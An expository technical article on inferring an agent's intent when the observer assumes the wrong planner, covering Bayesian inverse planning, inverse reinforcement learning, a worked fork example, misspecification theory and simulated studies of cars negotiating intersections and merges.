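# Inferring an agent's intent when it plans differently from what the observer assumes

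## How an observer infers intent, and where the assumed planner enters

In intent inference, an observer tries to work out what an agent wants to achieve, called its intent, from what the agent does. The observer can be a person, a robot or a program. A driver infers intent when the car ahead slows before a junction, and an economist does it when using people's purchases to estimate how much they would pay for a shorter commute. Researchers represent an intent as one goal from a finite list, as a reward function (a rule that gives each step a number, higher for what the agent wants more), or as a single unknown number in an objective that the observer otherwise knows.

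An observer cannot infer an agent's intent from its actions alone. A man who walks past a café may dislike coffee, may have missed the sign, or may be heading for a better café around the corner. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs some view of how the man's wants and knowledge lead to his actions. The procedure that turns an agent's wants and knowledge into actions is its planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the observer's assumption about this procedure the "behavioural model", and remark that a complete account of how human preferences relate to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Nobody has such an account, so the planner in the observer's model (the assumed planner) nearly always differs somewhat from the one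 the agent uses (the true planner). This planner mismatch can be harmless, but it can also lead the observer to infer a false intent, sometimes with great confidence.

Psychologists and computer scientists came to the problem separately. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that people make sense of an agent's actions by assuming it acts rationally and working back to its intent. The same three researchers developed the idea in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), which gave it its usual name. In machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, in which the intent is a reward function. Goal recognition is the variant in which the intent is one of a finite list of goals. Economists were already estimating preferences from choices over time, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice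 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys that work alongside IRL. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Bayes' rule for intent

Most of these methods rest on one line of probability, or on something close to it:

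P(intent | actions) ∝ P(actions | intent) × P(intent)

The last factor is the prior, the observer's probability for each intent before seeing any actions. The left side is the posterior, the probability after seeing the actions. The sign ∝ means the observer computes the product for every candidate intent and then rescales the results to sum to one.

The assumed planner enters through the middle factor, the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if the agent had a given intent. For a sequence of actions, the likelihood is a product with one term per step, P(action | situation, intent), the probability that an agent with that intent would choose that action in that situation. The observer needs an assumed planner to give each term a value.

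The assumed planner plays the same role in more elaborate versions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers the agent's beliefs together with its goal, but still needs a rule for how an agent with those beliefs and that goal acts. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to supply the probability of each action. The language model then serves as the assumed planner, and how it predicts the next action from a goal is harder to inspect than a formula.

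### The planners that observers usually assume

The simplest assumption is that the agent is optimal, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest Q(s, a). Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. It equals the reward of this step plus the rewards of later steps, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Assuming optimality makes the inference brittle. An intent gets probability zero if any observed action would be a mistake under it, so if the agent errs often enough, the observer rules out every intent on the list.

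The Boltzmann-rational planner allows for mistakes:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

In this model, the agent is more likely to choose better actions, and the rationality coefficient β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its behavior approaches optimal. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir introduced this likelihood to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and combined it with a prior over reward functions.

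The maximum causal entropy planner is similar, but it maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus at each step for the randomness (entropy) of its choices. Its choice rule has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann agent's, but uses a different Q. The Boltzmann agent values each action as though it would make no mistakes afterwards, whereas the maximum-entropy agent's values allow for its later randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with two train routes, a direct one and one with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. An optimal traveller may take the route with changes, while a maximum-entropy traveller favours the direct route because small mistakes are less likely to disrupt it.

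In Bayesian IRL, the randomness in the formula represents the agent's errors. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, it represents passing tastes that the observer cannot see, and the agent always chooses optimally given those tastes. Under a particular assumption about how the tastes vary, these models give the same choice probabilities as the maximum-entropy model, so two observers can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the agent made any mistakes.

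All of these models assume that the agent can plan without difficulty. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, object that this assumption misdescribes agents whose plans fail and requires the observer to compute the best course of action for every candidate goal in advance. They propose a bounded planner that searches for a plan until it reaches a random limit on search steps, carries out the partial plan it has, and searches again from there. During the search, it explores a state with probability proportional to exp(−f / noise), where f is the cost of reaching the state plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. In this model the plan is hidden from the observer, so the likelihood of the actions is a sum over the plans the agent might have had.

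When the outcome depends on several agents, observers often assume equilibrium play, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such settings to infer social goals, such as whether one agent is trying to help another up a hill or hold it back.

### A fork in the road

A small example shows how assuming the wrong planner leads an observer to infer the wrong intent. An agent at a fork can go left for an immediate prize worth 1, or right for a prize worth θ that it gets two steps later. The agent's intent is θ, which is how much it wants the prize on the right. The observer knows that θ is either 1 or 4 and gives each value a probability of one half.

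The observer assumes a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Under that planner, left has the value 1 and right has the value 0.9² × θ = 0.81θ. The two likelihoods of a left turn are:

P(left | θ = 1) = e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.81) ≈ 0.55

P(left | θ = 4) = e¹ / (e¹ + e^3.24) ≈ 0.10

Now the agent turns left. Since the priors are equal, the posterior probability of θ = 4 is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.55), or about 15%. The agent then turns left at the same fork twice more, and the probability falls to about 0.5%. The observer is now almost certain that the agent has no special liking for the prize on the right.

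The true agent is also Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, but it looks only one step ahead. The prize on the right is farther away than that, so the agent assigns right a value of 0 and turns left with probability e / (e + 1), about 73%, whatever θ is. Its turns therefore carry no information about θ. An observer that modeled the planner correctly would assign a left turn the same probability, 0.73, under both values of θ. These likelihoods would cancel, and the probability of θ = 4 would stay at 50% after any number of trips.

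The agent turns right on 27% of trips, and each right turn doubles the mismatched observer's odds on θ = 4. But each left turn cuts those odds to less than a fifth of their previous value, and left turns are nearly three times as common, so the observer becomes nearly certain that θ = 1. If θ is 1, the observer is correct by luck. Across many such agents, half with each value of θ, the observer would be nearly certain every time but right only half the time.

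### Why more data makes it worse

The behaviour of the posterior at the fork follows a general law. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens to Bayesian beliefs when no hypothesis under consideration is true. Under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Those are the hypotheses nearest to the truth in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

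D(truth, hypothesis) = Σ P_true(x) × log [ P_true(x) / P_hypothesis(x) ]

where the sum runs over everything the observer might see. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for much richer families of hypotheses, with rates of convergence.

Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood under each hypothesis to that hypothesis's running score. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the posterior odds, apart from a constant for the prior. That difference grows on average by the difference between the two KL divergences per trip. At the fork, the true agent turns left on 73% of trips, which gives a divergence of 0.07 from the prediction for θ = 1 and 1.16 from the prediction for θ = 4. The gap is about 1.08, so a typical trip multiplies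 the odds on θ = 1 by e^1.08, or roughly three. Ten trips bring the odds to about 50,000 to 1.

How fast the observer becomes certain depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so adding the same amount to both would not change it. Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses with one another and has no step that compares the best of them with the world.

The law also implies that a planner mismatch is harmless unless it pushes the agent's behaviour past a point where the hypotheses' divergences are equal. With these two hypotheses, the divergences are equal when the agent turns left on about 28% of trips. Below that share the observer settles on θ = 4, and above it on θ = 1, whatever the agent's reasons for its turns. Exactly at that share, the posterior never settles. Its log odds follow a random walk with no drift, so the observer keeps switching from confidence in one answer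 to confidence in the other. Berk's paper already contained an example of this failure to converge.

Updating more cautiously helps in some of these cases. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, studied learners who move only part of the way from their old belief to the Bayesian one, and a smaller part as observations accumulate. Such a learner converges to the mixture of hypotheses nearest to the truth. If the agent at the fork went left on 40% of trips, the cautious observer would end with about two-thirds of its belief on θ = 1 and one-third on θ = 4, while the Bayesian would become certain of θ = 1. Caution doesn't help with the one-step agent, which goes left on 73% of trips. Every mixture of the two hypotheses predicts a share between 10% and 55%, so the nearest is θ = 1 alone, and the cautious observer becomes certain of it too.

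These results assume that the observer only watches and that the agent's way of acting stays the same. A robot that acts on its guess changes what it sees next, and Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that such a learner's actions sometimes fail to converge. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), most earlier work on imperfect human planners also assumes that the person's way of acting is fixed, which is false of anyone still learning the task.

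### Two other difficulties

Planner mismatch is easy to confuse with ambiguity, the problem that several intents fit the same behaviour equally well. Ambiguity arises even when the assumed planner matches the agent's exactly. For example, a reward function can be changed by adding a bonus for arriving in a state and subtracting a matching amount for leaving it. These changes cancel along every path, so the agent behaves as before. If h is any function of the state and s′ is the next state, the rewards r(s, a) and r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s) therefore lead to the same choices. Rawat and Rust give a more extreme case. For a maximum-entropy agent, the reward log P(a | s), which only restates how often the agent takes each action, fits any behaviour perfectly.

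When an observer assumes the right planner, intents that fit the agent's behavior equally well have equal likelihoods, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. For the one-step agent at the fork, the posterior correctly stays at 50%, because its turns are equally likely under either value. An observer who assumes the wrong planner misses this ambiguity by treating uninformative turns as evidence.

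The other neighbouring difficulty is that the observer's list of intents may lack the true one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. Suppose the agent at the fork plans exactly as the observer assumes but values the right-hand prize at 2.5. It goes left on 26% of trips, and the observer becomes certain that θ = 4. As before, the observer grows more confident in the nearest wrong hypothesis, but here the problem is easily fixed by adding 2.5 to the list, since the posterior will then converge on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a related distinction between behavioural misspecification, where the assumed decision model did not generate the actions, and statistical misspecification, where the observer's family of functions does not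 contain the right one.

Adding more candidate values of θ does not fix a planner mismatch, and it can remove the last sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the mismatched observer also considers a third value, θ = 0. An agent with the assumed planner and no interest in the right-hand prize goes left with probability e / (e + 1), or about 73%, the same as the actual agent, which never looks that far ahead. The new hypothesis therefore has zero KL divergence from the truth, and no test on turns at this fork could show that it is false. The observer predicts those turns perfectly while wrongly believing that the agent has no interest in the prize.

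Whether that matters depends on what the observer will use the answer for. Steinhardt and Evans, on the AI Alignment Forum, stress that a model can accurately predict what it observes and still infer the wrong values for what it can't observe, such as preferences. For forecasting turns at this fork, θ = 0 works as well as the truth. But suppose someone moves the right-hand prize next to the fork, one step away like the other. If its value is 4, the agent now sees it and goes right 95% of the time, while the observer still expects a left turn on 73% of trips. A robot that had removed the prize to be helpful, believing the agent didn't want it, would have made a worse mistake.

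### Ways in which a planner can differ

A true planner can differ from the assumed one in how far ahead it looks, how noisy it is, how it discounts the future, what it believes about the world, which options it considers, how it models other agents, and whether it takes the observer into account. The fork example gives a rough idea of how much some of these differences matter. In each row below, the agent values the right-hand prize at 4 and does not learn from its trips, while the observer still assumes the original planner and considers the same two candidate values.

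| How the agent differs from the assumed planner | Share of left turns | Where the observer's belief settles |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 10% | θ = 4 |
| Noisier, β = 0.5 | 25% | θ = 4, but more slowly |
| Much noisier, β = 0.25 | 36% | θ = 1 |
| Discounts at 0.65 per step instead of 0.9 | 33% | θ = 1 |
| Believes the right-hand prize is there only half the time | 35% | θ = 1 |
| Looks one step ahead | 73% | θ = 1 |
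| Never considers turning right | 100% | θ = 1 |

Noise is often the mildest of these. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for a maximum-entropy agent, assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward. If the agent is twice as consistent as the observer assumes, every inferred reward is twice as large, and the ranking of outcomes stays the same. The error matters more in the fork example, because the observer fixes the left-hand prize at 1 and so cannot rescale all the rewards together. Even there, the answer flips only if the agent is more than twice as noisy as assumed.

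Errors about discounting are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate proved that even a mild error in the discount factor, or in the observer's model of how actions change the world, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also proved exact conditions for when each standard planner tolerates a mismatch. Standard methods assume that the agent discounts by a constant factor per step, but a large body of behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, steep at first and flatter over longer delays.

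An agent's beliefs may differ from the observer's because the agent knows less or because it knows more. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the agent knows more. A doctor at the bedside sees things that never enter the patient's record. Someone who later infers the doctor's priorities from the record alone will find decisions that look poor and will distort the inferred reward to explain them. The paper's method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal.

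Agents also overlook things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver on a small grid who tends to overlook ice, and gave 100 of its trips to a standard IRL observer that assumes full attention. The observer had the true rewards and could fit the level of noise, a rate of purely random moves, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice, but the fit was still poor. The inferred driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided the second of two icy patches, although the original crossed both about equally often. Overlooking ice therefore led to different behaviour from liking it, whereas at the fork a preference and a failure to plan or notice can look the same. This is why it is hard to infer the intent of short-sighted or inattentive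 people.

The remaining two kinds arise when the agent is modelling someone else. An agent that expects a rival to reach the right-hand prize first half the time will behave like the one in the table that doubts the prize is there, and an observer unaware of the rival will again conclude that the agent does not want the prize. An agent that knows it is being observed may choose its actions for what they reveal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes an agent that models the observer as a goal recogniser, so that it can favour plans that make its goal easy to read. An observer who expects efficiency will see a detour made for clarity as a mistake or as evidence of some other goal. An agent with the same model of its observer could also choose the detour to mislead.

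## Two cars at an intersection, each assuming the other follows a baseline strategy

At a junction without signals or signs, each driver is both an observer and an agent. Whether one driver should go depends on whether the other will yield, which depends partly on what the other expects the first to do. Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019), in *How Shall I Drive?*, simulated such an encounter between two cars, each driven by a program. Each program infers the other's intent by assuming that the other follows a simple baseline strategy, though neither does. Part of their motivation was an incident reported by Waymo, the self-driving car company. One of its cars waited indefinitely at an intersection because the human drivers on the other road never came to a full stop, and the car took this as a sign that they wanted to go first.

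### The baseline strategy and the matching rule

The paper calls the automated car M and the human-driven car H, although programs drive both. At each step a car chooses a motion, meaning a plan for the next 100 steps. It wants a low total loss over the plan, and the loss at each step is

loss = safety loss + c × task loss

The safety loss grows steeply as the two cars get close inside the junction. The task loss penalises a car for not crossing in time. The number c is the car's intent, in effect its aggressiveness. A car with c = 1 tries not to be in the junction at the same time as the other car. With c = 10³ it pushes ahead but still avoids a collision, and with c = 10⁹ it is willing to collide.

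M's best motion depends on H's, and vice versa, so an observer cannot predict either car by working out what it would do alone. Ren and colleagues therefore have the observer assume that the two motions form a Nash equilibrium, in which each is a best reply to the other. There can be several equilibria. When two unaggressive cars approach a junction, for example, either car yielding while the other goes is an equilibrium. In *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2022) point out that a car can therefore know the other's objective exactly and still mispredict its path badly, because the two cars may settle on different equilibria.

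A driver who follows the baseline strategy lists all the equilibria of the game and picks one uniformly at random, so a motion that occurs in two of three equilibria has a probability of two-thirds.

To use this as an assumed planner, M has to know which game H thinks it is playing, and H does not know M's intent. M therefore works with two guesses. One is ĉ_H, M's guess at H's intent. The other is c̃_M, M's guess at what H takes M's intent to be. Ren and colleagues call a car "empathetic" if it keeps both guesses open. M picks the pair of guesses that minimises

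‖ û_H − u_H ‖²

where u_H is what H did at the last step and û_H is what H should have done, namely the first action of the motion that the baseline strategy makes most probable under those guesses. The list of candidate intents is short, so the program simply tries every pair. If several pairs tie for the best match, each gets the same probability. H's intent stays fixed during the encounter, so M multiplies the new probabilities for ĉ_H by those from earlier steps. It lets c̃_M change freely, since H may change its mind about M.

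This makes the inference brittle, much as assuming an optimal agent does. If an intent fits a single action slightly worse than the best candidate, its probability drops to zero and stays there.

### The strategies the cars really use

Ren and colleagues gave the cars three ways of planning. A reactive car estimates how likely each of the other car's future motions is, takes those probabilities as given, and picks its own motion to minimize expected loss. A proactive car takes into account that the other car will respond. For each motion it might make, it computes the other car's best reply under each candidate intent, and picks the motion that turns out best given those replies.

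The third strategy, which the paper calls socially aware, adds a courtesy term to the proactive car's loss:

β × E ‖ wanted motion − own motion ‖²

The wanted motion is the one the other car would most like this car to make. The program finds it from the equilibria that are best for the other car. With β = 0 the car is proactive, and with a large β it does whatever it believes the other car wants. Most experiments used β = 0.1.

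None of these strategies draws a motion at random from the equilibria, so in every run each car has a false model of how the other plans. The programs revise only their beliefs about intent.

### What happened at the junction

In the simulation, each car is 1.33 length units long, starts two units from the middle of the junction, and moves in a straight line. It has seven possible motions, ranging from backing up 1 unit to advancing 5 units over 100 steps. The observers consider only two intents, 1 and 10³. The true intents in the main runs were 1 and 10⁹, so an aggressive driver's true intent was also missing from the observers' list.

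A proactive M with c = 1 met a reactive H with c = 1. M drove on because it had calculated that H would yield. H's model assumes that every driver picks an equilibrium and doesn't include drivers who count on others yielding, so H concluded from M's advance that M was aggressive, and yielded. By the paper's measure, the time until each car does what the other expects, they agreed after a single step.

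H's belief was false, but H still predicted M's next moves correctly, just as the observer at the fork predicted left turns correctly while misjudging the prize. An aggressive driver and an unaggressive one who expects the other car to yield behave differently only when nobody yields. Ren and colleagues also ran that case, using an H with c = 10⁹. The same proactive M entered the junction and then had to back out, and the cars took 22 steps to agree, compared with one step when M was reactive.

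A courteous M also went ahead of the unaggressive, reactive H, but only narrowly, and agreement took 44 steps. Raising β to 0.15 or more gave H the right of way, but the time to agreement kept rising, to 57 steps at β = 0.5, before falling to 20 at β = 0.7. Ren and colleagues conclude that a car that is courteous but not courteous enough causes confusion.

Since the cars' real motions need not belong to any equilibrium, the matching rule sometimes gave the true intent a probability of zero. At other times it eliminated every candidate, one after another, and the program then reset its beliefs to a uniform distribution. The reset works as a crude alarm. It goes off only when the evidence has contradicted everything on the list, so it does nothing when the true intent has gone and a false one remains with a probability of 1. And when it does go off, the program discards what it has seen and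 starts again with the same wrong planner. (Later methods instead lower the observer's confidence in the planner model as its predictions fail.)

Two reactive cars with c = 1 never got across the intersection, a failure that probably has little to do with the mismatch. Each slowed down in case the other went fast, then both sped up, and the cycle repeated indefinitely. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the cars' identical settings, which make them take the same action at every step, and say that sufficiently different intents would break the deadlock. Their table of agreement times supports this explanation. When both cars were unaggressive, they failed to reach agreement if they used the same strategy, but reached it within 44 steps with any two different strategies.

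The study does not show how much harm the mismatch did. It covers one simulated junction with one pair of starting positions, and no car in it ever follows the baseline strategy, so the mismatched observers cannot be compared with observers whose assumption is correct. Ren and colleagues also did not give H a correct model of a proactive M, so it is unknown whether H would then have judged M's intent correctly, or would have refused to yield.

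### A driver who assumes that its own intent is known

Another experiment in the same paper is more informative because it changes only one assumption. A reactive M with c = 1 meets a reactive H with c = 10³. In one version, M can revise both of its guesses. In the other, it fixes c̃_M at 1, so it assumes H knows that M is unaggressive.

The two versions part after step 17, when H creeps forward with a motion of 1 and M stops. At that point each pair of intents has exactly one equilibrium:

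| What H takes M's intent to be | H's intent | M's motion | H's motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10³ | 0 | 5 |
| 10³ | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 10³ | 10³ | 1 | 1 |

If M keeps both guesses open, it finds that only the last row gives H a motion of 1. M concludes that H is aggressive and that H thinks M is aggressive too. M is right about H's intent, which is 10³, and stops before entering the junction.

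If M fixes c̃_M at 1, it considers only the top two rows, in which H should either stand still or advance by 5. H advances by 1, which is closer to 0 than to 5 (squared errors of 1 and 16), so M becomes certain that H is unaggressive. M keeps switching between a high and a low speed until step 37, when it infers that H may be more aggressive than it thought and abruptly backs off. On the equilibrium account, H was creeping because it expected M to push ahead. M was certain that H did not expect this, so it attributed H's caution to low aggressiveness.

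Both versions of M wrongly assumed that H followed the baseline strategy, when H was in fact reactive, but the mistake at this step came from a false assumption about what H knew. That assumption also affected the fit, since the best match under the fixed assumption left an error of 1 and the best match under the open one left none. The matching rule ignores this difference, as Bayes' rule would.

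Some of the same researchers then asked how often this matters. In *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) again simulated two cars at an uncontrolled intersection, but started them from a grid of 121 pairs of positions, with both cars moving at 18 metres per second. Each car was either aggressive or not, and both began with the same prior, which gave 80% probability either to the truth about both cars or to the opposite. When inferring intent, the cars assumed that actions were chosen with Boltzmann noise, using values computed from the Nash equilibrium, and they inferred the amount of noise as well. In fact, the cars always took the action they rated best. The researchers ran each case with two empathetic cars and with two cars that each assumed the other knew its intent, then compared the sum of the two cars' rewards.

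When the shared prior was wrong, as when two aggressive drivers each started out thinking that everyone was unaggressive, empathetic pairs did better and collided less than non-empathetic pairs. The non-empathetic cars never chose the policy that fitted the true intents. When the prior was right, empathy made little difference, so assuming that the other driver knows one's intent is harmless in that case. Empathetic cars chose the right policy mainly when they were behind, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is because the leading car's acceleration reveals more about its driver.

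The evidence is still thinner than 121 starting points suggest. The formal hypothesis was only that some set of starting positions exists in which empathy raises the total reward, and the results come as maps of trajectories without an average gain. The paper does improve on the reset to uniform beliefs. After each update the program mixes in a little of the original prior p₀,

p ← (1 − ε) p + ε p₀

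so no intent that had some probability at the start ever drops to zero for good.

In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) later counted collisions in a version with continuous levels of aggressiveness. They ran 300 intersection encounters between cars whose aggressiveness they drew at random. When both cars knew each other's aggressiveness from the start, there were no collisions. When each car had to infer the other's aggressiveness but assumed its own was already known to the other, there were 12. With their method, N-PACE, each car also tracks what the other has learned about it so far, which cut collisions to 4. Those 4 happened because the cars were already moving while they learned. When each car was also penalized for leaving the other with a wrong estimate, it drove in a way that showed its intent, and the only collision occurred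 at the lowest penalty setting.

In Soltanian and Zhang's lane-merging example, both drivers start out believing that the other is as cautious as the scale allows, at 100. The driver in the through lane is actually very aggressive, at 5, and the merging driver is at 80. With full information, the merging car yields. If each driver assumes that the other knows its intent, both estimates go wrong and the cars collide. With N-PACE, the merging car yields, but slightly late. However, N-PACE makes the demanding assumption that each car knows the other's learning rule and initial estimates. This is true in the simulations because both cars run the same program, but Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that it may not be true of people.

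### Inferring how the other driver reasons

These follow-ups correct what the observer assumes about the other driver's knowledge, but they do not help H tell a proactive driver from an aggressive one. Ren and colleagues suggested two ways to do that but tested neither. The observer could list several candidate strategies and infer which one the other driver is using along with the intent. This is easy when the list is short, but awkward for strategies with a continuous setting such as β. Alternatively, the observer could assume that the other driver minimizes a weighted sum of the different strategies' losses, and infer the weights.

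*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) does something close to the enumeration, with depth of reasoning as the unknown part of the planner. A level-0 driver seeks immediate reward and treats other cars as if they stood still. A level-1 driver plans against a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver plans against a level-1 driver, and so on. Drivers above level 0 choose actions by the Boltzmann rule. The observer starts with equal probabilities for all levels and updates them by Bayes' rule after each action. It then adjusts its estimate of the reward to make the recorded driving more likely, weighting each level by its probability, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

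Tian and colleagues trained this on 30 real merges from a public traffic dataset and tested it on another 15. In each, a driver had to leave a lane that was ending and join one with another car in it. They compared it with a method that puts every driver at the same fixed depth, and with one that decides in advance who leads and who follows. Each method learned its own rewards and then replayed the test merges:

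| Assumed planner | Yield-or-go decisions correct | Average distance from the real trajectories (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth inferred for each driver | 93% | 10.86 |
| Same fixed depth for everyone | 73% | 17.38 |
| Fixed leader and follower | 60% | 24.02 |

The learned rewards, and so the inferred intents, also differ. With inferred depth, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver in the through lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. This fits the common observation that drivers with right of way leave safety to those without it. With a fixed depth for everyone, both drivers appeared to care mainly about safety and comfort. With fixed roles, the through driver's weights depended on the random starting point of the optimisation. Over 15 trials, they fell into two groups, one with more weight on safety and the other with more weight on progress.

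Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so only the predictions can be tested, and 15 merges is a small sample. Tian and colleagues argue that people rarely play equilibria, but they did not run the obvious comparison, a method that assumes equilibrium play, on the traffic data. They also assume that a driver's depth of reasoning stays constant during a merge, though they noticed in the recordings that drivers sometimes seem to compete for the higher level in the first moments.

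A larger study has since tested equilibrium play on real drivers. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a Nash model with ten parameters per vehicle to 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. They use the equilibrium to compute who goes when, and do not claim that drivers solve games in their heads. The fitted model reproduced the recorded paths with an average error of 1.00 metre. Its error was 7.42 metres on 96 vehicles not used in the fitting, when given only each vehicle's route.

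The Nash model did better than all the alternatives tested. In cross-validation, its error was 3.61 metres lower than that of SUMO, a standard rule-based traffic simulator, but only 0.33 and 0.32 metres lower than that of versions in which drivers plan independently or cooperatively, respectively. The differences are statistically significant, so drivers do seem to respond to each other's self-interest. But most of the error remains whichever of the three planners one assumes, and an observer could hardly tell from the paths of a handful of cars which one was right.

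Khakpour and colleagues found that recorded trajectories do not determine how much weight a driver puts on avoiding predicted conflicts, the parameter closest to Ren and colleagues' aggressiveness. Ordinary traffic contains few near misses, so drivers with different weights produce similar trajectories. The weight matters a great deal in tight conflicts. With the original settings, 43% of simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings ended in a collision. Choosing this weight and the weight on steering effort to meet safety and comfort targets, and increasing the penalty for contact, reduced that to zero. A planner model can therefore pass a test on everyday driving and still give close to arbitrary inferences in tight conflicts, where a robot would most need to know the other driver's intent.

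### Drivers who hold different pictures of the game

An observer who isn't one of the drivers, such as a city engineer studying recordings of an intersection, faces a related difficulty. Inverse game methods, which infer players' objectives from their behavior, usually assume that the drivers know each other's objectives and that only the engineer has to infer them. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) calls this level-1 inference and drops the assumption. In its level-2 version, each driver has its own objective and a possibly false estimate of the other's. Each driver computes a Nash equilibrium of the game it believes it is in and plays its own part. The engineer has to infer both drivers' objectives and both estimates.

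Their example is a lane change. Two cars drive side by side on a two-lane road and both want the same lane, but each is wrong about where the other wants to go. In one such case, both drive overcautiously and neither gets ahead. A level-1 observer might conclude that both drivers are content to stay where they are. Khan and colleagues simulated 64 combinations of beliefs, all with the same true objectives. When the beliefs were accurate, the lane change went smoothly. With moderate errors it often still succeeded, sometimes through an aggressive manoeuvre, while larger errors often led to deadlock. The same pair of intents can thus produce very different behaviour, and an observer who assumes that the drivers understand each other can only attribute the differences to their intents.

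Khan and colleagues followed one encounter in which an initial deadlock eventually resolved. Early on, the level-1 and level-2 observers both wrongly inferred that the drivers were aiming for a point near the middle of the road, but later both found the correct lane. The level-2 observer also recovered one driver's false belief about the other. It did not recover the second driver's false belief, because that belief no longer affected what the drivers did once the cars had separated. During the deadlock, the level-2 observer wrongly inferred that each driver believed the other was heading for the middle of the road.

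Khan and colleagues attribute this early error to the level-2 loss, which they prove is not convex even in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A search by small improvements can therefore get stuck at an explanation that is only locally the best. They also derive upper and lower bounds on how badly level-1 inference must fit when the drivers' beliefs about the game differ. The proof of the lower bound appears to have a gap. It assumes that the best level-1 fit must use one game to reproduce every driver's whole imagined plan, including the actions the driver expected from the others. But the loss counts only what each driver actually did, and a single false game can sometimes reproduce that exactly. If so, a perfect fit does not guarantee that the drivers understood each other.

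Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* that most inverse-game methods make a robot too confident because they return a single best estimate. When a car has just entered an intersection, such a method may settle on "going straight", while an experienced driver would still allow for a sudden left turn. Their method trains a neural network built around a Nash solver to infer a posterior over the other driver's objective from the car's movements and from camera images, which can show a turn signal. The solver still assumes that both drivers play a Nash equilibrium of one shared game, so the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about how the other driver plans.

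Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, worked out what it costs the players themselves when their models of the game differ. Each player i computes the Nash equilibrium of the game it believes in and plays its own part. The game-to-real gap is the cost that the player actually incurs minus the cost it predicted. They study games in which player i chooses a number u_i and has the cost

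J_i = ½ u_i² − u_i × (Σ_j P_ij u_j + ε_i)

Here P_ij measures how much player j's action affects player i, and ε_i is an outside influence on player i, such as demand for a firm's product. The paper proves that for any disagreement between the players about ε or P, however small, and any bound, there are games in which every player's gap exceeds that bound.

A two-player example shows why. Suppose each player's action raises the other's payoff with a weight of 0.9, and both outside influences are 1. Player 1 knows all this and computes an equilibrium in which both play 10 and its own cost is −50 (a negative cost is a gain). Player 2 mistakenly thinks player 1's outside influence is 0.9, so it plays 9.53. Player 1's cost is then −45.7, and the gap of 4.3 comes entirely from player 2's mistake. If the weight is 0.99 instead, the same mistake raises player 1's cost by about 492, because each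 player responds to what it expects the other to do, and those responses amplify a small error more as the weight approaches 1. The predicted gain also grows, to 5,000, so the loss can be "arbitrarily large" in absolute terms but rises only from about 9% to 10% of the predicted gain.

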